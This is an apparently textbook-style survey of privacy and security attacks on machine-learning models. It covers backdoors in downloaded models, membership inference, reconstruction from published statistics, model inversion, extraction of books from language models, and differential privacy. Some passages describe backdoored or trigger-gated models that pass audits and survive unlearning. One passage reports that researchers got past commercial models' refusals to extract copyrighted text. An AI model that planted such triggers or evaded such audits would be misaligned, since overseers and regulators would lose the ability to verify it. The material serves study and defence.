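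The guarantees apply when the right answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. No one has shown that this holds for diagnoses from chest scans. Errors also grow with the number of inputs. In the basic linear method, the error of a model with n inputs must usually be no more than 1/(20n) of the error the user will accept. For an image with 3,072 inputs, that is 1/61,440. But the method needs no labelled records, whereas the number needed to learn a new linear model grows at least in proportion to n. The 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

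### Downloaded models

A hospital that downloads a model also downloads any backdoor in it. The publisher may not know about the backdoor, since the poison could have come from a web page or from another model the publisher built on. One backdoored release can therefore reach every group that adapts it, and experiments by Hu and colleagues show that further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor.

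Publishers can digitally sign a model file. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. This protects against an attacker replacing the model on a download site, but not against poisoned training data, because a publisher's signature on a poisoned model is just as valid.

A provenance record lists the data, code and earlier models that went into a release. If someone later finds poison in one of those datasets, the hospitals can check whether their model used it. The record is only as reliable as the people who wrote it, unless the hospitals can verify the training. A supplier can prove cryptographically that it followed the stated procedure, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues add that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in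 training, because their white-box backdoor changes only those numbers.

Ordinary security scanners look for malicious program code, which some model formats can run when a user opens the file, while backdoor scanners search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Kaneko tested one backdoor scanner, Piccolo, on triggers that required several strings to appear together. Piccolo supplied enough information to reconstruct the rule for triggers of up to eight strings, but at ten strings most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The scan also used the attacker's intended output, which a hospital usually would not know. A clean result thus means only that the scanner found none of the triggers it can look for.

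Hu and colleagues recommend checking what a model does as well as what it contains, for instance by isolating it from other systems and requiring a person to approve risky commands. This would help with an assistant that can run software, but a diagnostic model can do harm without issuing a risky command. A false "healthy" result looks like any other answer, so catching it would take a doctor's own reading of the scan or a second model from a separate source.

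## Testing whether a record was in the training data

An attacker who can only query a finished model may still be able to infer from its behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This attack is called membership inference. Suppose the hospitals train a model only on patients with a rare lung disease, to predict how the disease progresses. An insurer who establishes that a client's record was in the training data also learns that the client has the disease.

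The insurer has two hypotheses to compare: training included the record, or it did not. Suppose the insurer holds the record and finds that the model predicts this client's progress almost exactly. If 40% of models trained with the record would do so, but only 5% of models trained without it, then:

likelihood ratio = 0.40 / 0.05 = 8

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If 1% of the insurer's clients were in the training data, a ratio of 8 raises the odds that this client was among them from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5%.

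A test's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the records with the largest likelihood ratios gives the highest possible true-positive rate for any given false-positive rate.

Some harmful inferences about a person don't depend on whether her data was used. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise the premiums of every smoker. This harms a smoker who took part in the study, but it would have harmed her just as much if she hadn't, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without her. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argue that if a model works on new people, its creator cannot prevent inferences of this kind. They therefore measure what a model reveals about the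 people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

### Pooled DNA

Genetic studies of disease compare how often variants occur in people with and without the disease, at hundreds of thousands of positions called markers. Researchers used to publish the frequencies for each group, partly because they believed that pooling hid the individuals. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it did not. At each marker, they calculated:

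D = |person − reference| − |person − pool|

Here "person" is the share of a person's two gene copies that carry the variant (0, 0.5 or 1), and the other two numbers are the variant's frequencies in the general population and in the pool. D is positive when the person's share is closer to the pool's frequency than to the population's.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the population, and a woman with two copies joins a pool of 100 people. On average, she raises the pool's frequency to 0.505, so D is 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005. Chance differences between pools of this size are about 0.035, so one marker reveals almost nothing. But averaging over 10,000 independent markers of this kind divides the chance variation by 100, to 0.00035, which makes her effect 14 times as large as the chance variation.

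Homer and colleagues tested the method on DNA they had mixed themselves. In every mixture of more than 40 people, they identified everyone present without a false positive. In one of these mixtures, 47 people together supplied 5% of the DNA, about 0.1% each. In mixtures of two people, the method also flagged close relatives of the people present.

The method needs only the frequencies, which the studies published. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, closed public access to these frequencies for studies they funded. In the same collection of views, Bruce Weir summarises two re-analyses. One found that the test rarely flags people outside the study but may miss many who were in it, and that a poorly matched reference group or markers inherited together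 can distort its results. The other restated the problem as a likelihood ratio and found that a reliable answer requires many markers or a small study.

NIH reopened most of the summaries in 2018. In *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, Green (2018) writes that the agency knew of no case in which anyone had matched a person to a study this way, except in research on the attack itself. The policy allowed extra protection for studies of isolated populations or stigmatising traits. The risk is low partly because the attacker must already have the target's genome. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* weakens that reassurance by presenting a test that doesn't require the target's genome. However, this test detects a sequence of linked variants in the database, not a named person. In a draft policy, NIH (2025) gave genomic summaries as an example of data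 that typically should not need access controls.

### Imitating the target model

A trained model also summarises pooled data, but the attacker has no simple formula for how one record changes its outputs. Shokri and colleagues solved this by training imitations of the model, called shadow models, on data the attacker controls. This data can come from a similar population, from general statistics about that population, or from a search for inputs the target model classifies with high confidence.

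The attacker trains each shadow model in the same way as the target, ideally through the same commercial service. The attacker then queries each shadow model with records from that model's training data and with records outside that data, and labels each answer "in" or "out". Next, the attacker trains an attack model on these labelled answers to distinguish the two groups. Finally, the attacker queries the target with the record of interest and passes the answer to the attack model.

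Shokri and colleagues tried this on models they trained on 10,000 shopping records using Google's and Amazon's services. Median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy for Google was still 90% when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data. On hospital discharge records from Texas, accuracy exceeded 70%.

The attack works because training lowers the loss on the records it uses, as it did for the first patient in the toy diagnostic model. A simpler attack skips the shadow models and flags every record whose loss is below a fixed threshold as a member of the training set. This can wrongly flag a typical healthy scan, which has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and miss a scan of a rare condition, which may have a high loss even after training.

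### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare the target model's loss on a record with other models' losses on the same record. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, trains many shadow models on random subsets of data, so that some train on the record and others do not. The attacker computes the record's loss on every shadow model, then fits one normal curve to the losses from models that trained on the record and another to the rest. The likelihood ratio is the height of the first curve at the target model's loss, divided by the height of the second curve at the same point.

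The table shows two invented scans. The standard deviation of the losses is 0.05 for the common condition and 0.5 for the rare one.

| Scan | Average loss if included | Average loss if not | Loss on target model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common condition | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Rare condition | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 55 |

A fixed threshold would flag the common scan first, because its loss is much lower. LiRA instead finds almost no evidence either way about the common scan and strong evidence that the rare one was in the training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading (2024)* explains that adjusting the threshold to each record greatly improves these attacks. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions (2026)*, knowing the model's parameters adds little, because a record's final loss is the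 best single clue to membership.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to score these attacks by their accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. That score can hide a serious threat, as an example from Carlini and colleagues shows. One attack always determines correctly whether a record was in the training data for a known 0.1% of people, and guesses at random for everyone else. Another is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is a threat.

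On an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, the fixed-threshold attack had an average accuracy of 60%. Yet among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely members of the training set, only 48% were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found no members. It was good only at recognising non-members, whose losses were sometimes very high.

Members are also usually a small fraction of the people an attacker might test. Suppose an insurer tests 100,000 clients, of whom 1,000 were in the training data.

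| Attack | Average accuracy | Members flagged | Others flagged | Flagged clients who are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% true positives, 40% false positives | 60% | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
| 5% true positives, 0.1% false positives | 52% | 50 | 99 | 34% |

The second attack has lower average accuracy, but a record it flags is far more likely to have been in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. LiRA's true-positive rate under this condition was about ten times that of earlier attacks.

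### Tests on language models

Membership inference attacks that had seemed to work well on large language models often barely beat guessing when researchers drew members and non-members from the same source. Several studies had reported scores of about 0.8 on AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5. The test sets in these studies were flawed because the researchers did not know exactly what the models had trained on, so they treated texts from before the end of data collection as members and later texts as non-members. An attack can do well on such a test by recognising recent topics. For example, if the later texts mention a new drug, an attack can use the drug's name to separate the two groups without querying the model.

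This left open whether language models leak little or the attacks were weak. Most attacks had avoided shadow models because training them takes so much computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They chose each model's training texts at random from a fixed collection, so members and non-members differed only by chance. They then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target. Every model in the table made one pass through its training text, which had about 20 tokens per model parameter.

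| Parameters | 10 million | 85 million | 302 million | 489 million | 604 million | 1,018 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

Strong attacks therefore work on language models, but not well under ordinary training. More shadow models would hardly help, since doubling them from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The larger models in the table also had more training text, but when Hayes and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones leaked more.

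Training on the same data more than once clearly raised the attack's AUC. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Against a model with 140 million parameters, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. But AUC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, and at some very low false-positive rates, the attack had fewer true positives after later passes than after earlier ones.

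The attack's most confident guesses were also unreliable. In a collection where half the texts were members, LiRA ranked 1,000 texts as the most likely members for the 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were members and 287 were not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If only 1% of candidates had been members, the same ratio would have given each flagged text only about a 2.5% chance of being a member. Longer texts and texts used late in training were more vulnerable to the attack, but many individual predictions could change with the random order of the training data.

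These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the figures do not establish how much a commercial model leaks. A low score on a membership test would not establish this either. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, built language models with billions of parameters that passed standard loss-based audits but reproduced a hidden training text exactly when given one particular prompt. Building such a model requires control of the training run or the service, so the result is mainly a warning to regulators who rely on a supplier's audit.

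### Generalisation and leakage

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. Overfitting is an obvious source of leakage, and reducing it is already a goal of ordinary training. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) measured the connection between overfitting and leakage in image classifiers, each trained on 30,000 small photographs. The study used augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered copies of each image, and attacked the trained models with LiRA. Guessing would give a true-positive rate of 0.1% in the last column.

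| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 19.56% |
| Blanking out patches | 99.2% | 76.49% | 9.95% |
| Mirroring | 98.75% | 72.59% | 4.52% |
| Cropping | 95.75% | 84.26% | 0.73% |
| All techniques | 94.94% | 89.15% | 0.18% |

Using every technique made the model much more accurate and cut the attack's success by a factor of about 100. So a defence against this attack need not make a model less useful, at least when the original training was poor. Stopping training early reduced the attack's true-positive rate from 18.28% to 0.16%, but it also lowered test accuracy from 76.8% to 68.3%.

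The gap between training and test accuracy cannot fully explain leakage, although Rahmani and colleagues conclude that better generalisation directly reduces it. With mirroring as the only augmentation, the gap was larger than with no augmentation (26 points against 23), yet the attack found less than a quarter as many members. Rahmani and colleagues also report that Carlini and colleagues found up to a hundredfold variation in vulnerability among models that generalised about equally well, and that the more accurate models tended to be more vulnerable.

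The figure of 0.18% may partly reflect a weakness in the attack. Training shadow models in the same way as the target normally helps an attacker, but it made the attack worse against the model trained with all the techniques, perhaps because the attacker could not reproduce the random alterations. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* notes that querying a model with several altered copies of a record strengthens LiRA. It also found that the attack's success was strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss, which developers can calculate without running an attack.

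An average over all records can still hide a few that are badly exposed. Oualha (2025), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that models tend to memorise rare classes, which makes members of minorities easy targets. Carlini and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Feldman and others suggesting that the best possible accuracy may require some memorisation. For example, if the hospitals have only one scan of a rare disease, a model can learn the disease's appearance only from that scan, so its answer for that patient will depend on whether the scan was in the training data.

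### A limit on every test

The hospitals could round the model's probabilities or return only a diagnosis, but some attacks need only the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues write that later attacks defeated many defences that lacked a proof. Differential privacy provides a proof. It is a property of a training procedure that includes some randomness. Take any two datasets that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

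probability that the first dataset gives a model in S ≤ e^ε × probability that the second does + δ

The number e is about 2.718. A small ε (epsilon) means that one record hardly changes the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker would answer "member". If the first dataset contains the record, the probability on the left is the true-positive rate. If the second dataset lacks it, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

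true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, δ near zero and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can have a true-positive rate above about 0.27%. With ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models for which the attacker would answer "not a member" gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it is 99.97%.

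When δ is zero, e^ε is also the largest possible likelihood ratio. An insurer who starts with a 1% probability that a record was in the training data can therefore raise it to at most 2.7% if ε = 1, 6.9% if ε = 2, and 97% if ε = 8.

The same guarantee looks different when measured by average accuracy. Che and colleagues prove that including a record can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1), and that some procedures reach this maximum. For ε = 1, the maximum is 0.46, which would allow an attack with 73% average accuracy and a false-positive rate of about 27%. Its results would still be weak evidence about any one person.

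Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, even if they have every other record or have poisoned the training data to increase the leak. It does not hide facts about the population, so a differentially private study can still show that smoking causes cancer. The guarantee also applies to each record rather than each person. If a patient contributes ten scans, the simple rule multiplies ε by ten, although Che and colleagues show that this somewhat overstates the maximum effect.

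### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy changes the gradient step. At each step, the computer:

1. picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one;
2. shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C, so that no record can have a larger effect than that;
3. adds up the gradients, adds random noise to every entry of the total, and divides by the batch size;
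4. uses the result to update the parameters.

In the toy model, the first patient's gradient was (−2, −1), with a length of about 2.24. Clipping with C = 1 reduces it to (−0.89, −0.45). Suppose the batch has 100 records, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each entry of the summed gradients. After the sum is divided by 100, the patient's contribution has a length of 0.01, and the typical noise in each entry is also 0.01. An attacker therefore learns little from one step about whether she was in the batch. Every step adds to the total privacy loss, so a longer training run needs more noise per step for the same ε.

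The model can still learn a pattern that all 100 records share, because their gradients add up to about 100 times the noise, but a pattern in only one record is no larger than the noise. The method therefore hides individuals by limiting what the model can learn from each one, which most limits what it can learn about rare diseases.

Noise also accumulates across parameters. In a model with a million parameters, noise of 0.01 in each entry has a total length of about 10, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. Raising the batch size from 100 to 10,000 reduces the total length of the noise to about 0.1, but each step then takes 100 times as many gradient calculations.

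Published results show how much this can reduce accuracy. In 2022, Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no extra data, whereas the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues trained reached 95.2%. De and colleagues lost less accuracy when they started from a model pre-trained on a large image collection, but the guarantee then covered only the images used in the later training. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters trained from scratch with ε = 2. Google judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it is weaker for a person whose details appear in many sequences.

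## Recovering data from statistics and from models

A membership-inference attacker already has a person's record and learns only whether a model was trained on it, while other attackers recover content they did not have. These recovery methods use different inputs and produce different results, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

| Attack | Starting material | Result |
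|---|---|---|
| Linkage | Records without names, and outside facts about a person | A name for a record that someone had already released |
| Reconstruction | Published totals, averages or counts | Records that nobody released |
| Model inversion | A model's parameters or answers | A typical example of a class, or a likely value for a missing attribute |
| Training-data extraction | A model that produces text or images | A copy, or near-copy, of a training text or image |

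### Linking records to names

Records stripped of names can still be identified if their remaining fields also appear elsewhere with a name attached. In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney matched Massachusetts hospital records to a public voter list by date of birth, sex and postcode, and found the governor's record. One response is k-anonymity, which makes such fields less precise until each combination of values that occurs appears in at least k records.

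This requires the publisher to know in advance which fields an outsider could look up. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed why that fails for data about people's habits. The film-rental company Netflix had released 500,000 subscribers' ratings, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. No single film is enough to identify a subscriber, but any film can help, since the subscriber may be a colleague the attacker has heard talk about it.

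Each subscriber had rated only a small fraction of the films, often including some that few others had rated. For the vast majority of records, the dataset contained no other record that was even similar. Suppose an attacker knows roughly when a colleague rated four films and what she thought of them, and each of these facts fits one subscriber in 100. If the facts were independent, the average number of strangers who fit all four would be:

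500,000 / 100⁴ = 0.005

The release covered an eighth of Netflix's subscribers, so the colleague had a 0.125 chance of being in it. A record that fits all four facts would therefore be hers about 96% of the time (0.125 / 0.130).

The attack scores every record against the known facts about a person and looks for one that fits clearly better than the rest. It needed between two and eight ratings per person, and it worked even when dates were off by up to 14 days and some facts were wrong. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried it on about 50 people, using their public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, and found two of them in the Netflix data, along with their apparent political preferences. That is a small demonstration, but the sparseness of the data suggests that most other subscribers were also exposed. Making the published ratings less exact affects the attack in the same way as making the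 attacker's knowledge less exact. Enough of this would stop the attack, but the ratings would then be little use for predicting what people like.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works on ordinary text instead of tables of ratings and dates. The system uses language models to pick out identifying details, search for similar profiles and check the best candidates. With internet access, it identified users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours. Doctors' letters may therefore still identify patients even after the hospitals remove the names.

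### Solving for the records behind published totals

A hospital can publish nothing but totals and still reveal every record. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for three patients, with a value of 1 for a patient who has a disease and 0 for one who does not. The hospital publishes two totals:

x₁ + x₂ = 1

x₂ + x₃ = 2

The second total is 2, so x₂ and x₃ must both be 1, and the first total then makes x₁ equal to 0. If the hospital had reported the second total as 1, an error of one, two sets of records would fit, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which differ for every patient.

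In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors in a database's answers must be to protect individual records when it answers many questions. Suppose a hospital will say how many people in any chosen group have a disease, always with an error of at most E. The attacker looks for a list of guesses about who has the disease that gives totals within E of every answer. At least one such list exists, because the true records meet this condition.

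If the attacker's list marks k ill patients as healthy, the true total for this group is k and the list's total is 0. The hospital's answer is within E of both, so k is at most 2E. The same limit applies to healthy patients whom the list marks as ill, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E patients. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 10, the attacker is right about at least 960.

Asking about every possible group is impractical, since 1,000 patients form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim's main theorem shows that an attacker needs far fewer questions. For n patients, asking about on the order of n × (log n)² randomly chosen groups is enough to recover nearly all the records with standard optimisation software, provided that the errors are small compared with √n. Preventing this attack requires errors of at least the order of √n, but errors of that size do not guarantee safety, because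 an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited questions could still recover all but about 4√n of the records correctly.

For 10,000 patients, √n is 100. An error of 100 matters little in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 30 useless, so the noise mainly damages statistics about small groups. The hospital can add less noise if it answers fewer questions. The theorem covers totals in general, and the gradients that clients send in federated learning are totals computed from records.

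### The census dispute

The US Census Bureau tried reconstruction on its own 2010 census. From the published tables, its researchers built a record of location, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people counted. Of these records, 46% matched the confidential ones exactly, or 71% allowing an error of one year in age. By linking the rebuilt records to commercial data with names, the researchers correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The Bureau cited the experiment when it adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

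Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the experiment had no control group. Census blocks, the smallest areas in the tables, often contain enough people for a random guess to match somebody. In their simulation, a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone their block's most common race and ethnicity would be correct for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives a match rate of about 41%, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

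This is a strong objection to the 46% figure. John Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, and his colleagues later answered it with different evidence. They found that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, the tables allowed only one solution when ages were grouped into 38 bands. An attacker could establish this from public data alone. In those blocks, they inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who were unique in their block by age and sex and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. The guessing rule in the simulation would have been wrong about all of these people.

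Reconstruction is therefore a real risk for people who differ from their neighbours, even if chance explains most of the original matches. Critics can still argue that age and race are not very sensitive, and that the noise in the 2020 tables does more harm than reconstruction because it distorts figures for small towns and minorities.

### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker picks an output, such as one person's name in a face-recognition system, and adjusts an input to maximize the model's confidence in that output. Like evasion, the search uses gradients, but it can start from a blank image and change it by any amount.

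Suppose training used two photographs of a woman, in which a certain pixel has brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and the model scores a new brightness x by its closeness to both:

score = −(x − 0.2)² − (x − 0.8)²

The score is highest at x = 0.5, a brightness that neither photograph has. Inversion therefore finds the input that the model scores highest for the class, which may not resemble any one training image.

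Such an average can still identify someone. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart inverted a system that recognised 40 people. Skilled crowd workers used the resulting images to pick the right person from a line-up with up to 95% accuracy. This worked because each class contained images of only one person. If the class is "lung disease", inversion gives a typical diseased lung that belongs to no patient. Later attacks use an image generator trained on other faces. The results look like photographs, but much of the detail comes from the generator, so realism is not evidence that the attacker has recovered a training image.

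Inferring a sensitive attribute calls for similar caution. Suppose a model recommends 5 milligrams of a drug for most patients but 3 for those with a certain gene variant. Anyone who knows that a patient takes 3 milligrams can infer the variant. But like the insurer's inference about smokers, this works equally well for people whose records weren't in the training data.

### Copying text out of language models

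A language model can reproduce training text word for word. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and others generated text with OpenAI's GPT-2, checked 1,800 suspicious samples and found 604 that copied training text, including some that had appeared in only one document. In 2023, Milad Nasr and others recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200. Image generators can also reproduce their training images, but apparently do so less often. Another 2023 study generated 175 million images from the captions of the most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and found about 100 near-copies.

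Recent work has concentrated on books, partly because of copyright lawsuits. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters are public. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × ... × p₅₀

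Each p is the probability of the correct next token. Even if every p were 90%, the product would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the product was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They also tested books published after the models were trained. In one, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, so chance cannot explain the extractions.

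Results varied greatly between books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could produce passages covering 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages it would produce with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the book. For most books, coverage was below 2%. The model could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books, but this average includes a few books it had memorised almost completely.

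The attacker must supply the text before each passage, so coverage alone does not mean that someone could get a whole book this way. Cooper and colleagues therefore also started the model with the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. The result was almost identical to the book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case.

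Commercial services add refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such services in August and September 2025. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that appears in the output in the right order, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the same *Harry Potter* book.

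| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request to continue the text, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers got around their refusals. GPT-4.1 still stopped at the end of the first chapter. Each figure comes from one run with settings chosen for that model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most experiments on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the book, though even 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* was about 3,700 words. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

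In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that further training can undo the safeguards. They fine-tuned three commercial models on a creative-writing task using one author's novels, then tested them on books by other authors. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. This figure counts any match of five or more words in any of 100 attempts at each passage, so it is not comparable with the recall in the table. On average, matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the matched text, and matches of 50 words or more made up only 5.6%. Some of the short matches could be common phrases. The evidence is much stronger for a few books, such as *Coraline*, where GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of the text in matches of at least 50 words.

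A control experiment suggests that the text was already in the models. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which the models had almost certainly seen before, had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on newly generated stories produced almost no long matches. Liu and colleagues also measured several books on Llama 3.1 405B at successive stages of training. The version without safety training reproduced up to 92% of a book by the five-word measure. Training it to follow instructions cut coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, but fine-tuning then raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so the instruction training had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it.

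### Why accuracy may require memorisation

Vitaly Feldman's argument that accuracy may require memorisation comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), which concerns the labels a classifier learns. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, set out the measure that Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang use:

memorisation score = P(correct label if trained with the record) − P(correct label if trained without it)

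If models trained with a scan diagnose it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it 40% of the time, its score is 0.55. Feldman's argument runs as follows:

1. Cases fall into many small groups, such as rare diseases, which together make up a substantial share of all cases.
2. Many of these groups appear in the training data exactly once.
3. The other groups do not reveal the right label for such a case, so a model trained without it can only guess.
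4. Some of the single cases come from groups that will appear again, while others are errors or oddities, and the learner cannot tell which are which.
5. A learner that ignores single cases will therefore do badly on future members of their groups. To be as accurate as possible, it has to fit these cases, and fitting a label that nothing else in the data predicts is memorisation.

Suppose the hospitals have 10,000 scans, and 1,000 diseases appear once each. If each disease affects one patient in 10,000, these diseases account for 10% of future patients. If a model has to guess between two treatments for them, it will be wrong half the time, which lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. But suppose the single cases came from a much larger pool of diseases, each affecting one patient in a million. The same 1,000 diseases would then account for 0.1% of future patients, and ignoring them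 would lower accuracy by only 0.05 points. The conclusion depends on how common the rare groups really are.

It also depends on nothing else predicting the label. If a model pre-trained on other data can already recognise the disease, it can classify the hospitals' only case without memorising it. A high score also does not prove that a record is valuable, since Do and colleagues produced images with high scores by distorting existing ones.

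A model can memorize the diagnosis attached to a scan without storing the scan. Gavin Brown and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for some specially constructed tasks, an accurate model must encode nearly everything about many of its training records, including irrelevant details. No one has shown that ordinary language modelling is such a task. Feldman's theorem also does not show that a model needs to be able to recite *Harry Potter*, because the theorem concerns rare cases and popular text tends to appear in training data many times. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's popularity and how much of it models reproduced.

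### Memorised but not extractable, and the reverse

A secret can affect a model's behaviour even if an attacker cannot extract it. Suppose a secret code has four characters, each chosen from 16 symbols. After training, the model narrows each character to four equally likely symbols, one of which is correct. The probability it assigns to each correct symbol has risen from 1/16 to 1/4, so it has memorised something about the code. But 4⁴ = 256 codes remain equally likely, so an attacker with 16 guesses has only a 6.25% chance of finding the right one.

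Che and colleagues trained a small network on data with this structure. The probability of each correct symbol rose by 0.187 on average, almost exactly as in the example, but the true code ranked only 26th of the 256 candidates. A test based on loss would flag this secret as leaked, even though a list of 16 guesses did not include it.

In the reverse case, a model passes loss-based audits but still recites the hidden text mentioned earlier when given one particular prompt. Che and colleagues used such text to test unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget. They planted one secret in the ordinary way and another behind a hidden trigger, then trained the model until a standard check, which used only the ordinary prompt, indicated that it had forgotten both. In one model, recovery of the ordinary secret fell from 92% to 2%, but the trigger still produced the other secret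 81% of the time. In three other tests, the trigger worked every time.

This gap is limited. Common membership audits detected most of the longer secrets, and the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, detected every secret planted through fine-tuning. The audits all failed only on a specially built service that looked up the secret outside the model.

Differential privacy limits extraction as well as membership inference, but the limit depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Let κ be the probability that the attacker's list of guesses would include the secret even if the model had never trained on it. When δ is zero, Che and colleagues' bound gives:

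probability of extraction ≤ e^ε × κ

Ten guesses at a random six-digit code succeed with probability κ = 0.00001, so with ε = 2 the attacker's chance is at most about 0.00007. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, κ is at least 0.5, so the formula gives a number above 1 and doesn't limit the attacker. In an experiment with ε = 1, the attacker recovered an easily guessed secret 41% of the time. Guessing without the model would have succeeded 35.5% of the time, so most of that success is not evidence of a leak. Under the same protection, the attacker recovered a secret with 1,024 equally likely values only 1% of the time.

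### Deduplication, filters and private training

Removing repeated text from the training data is the easiest remedy. During ordinary fine-tuning, Che and colleagues measured memorisation of a planted text on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Copies in the training data | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation score | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.178 | 0.552 |

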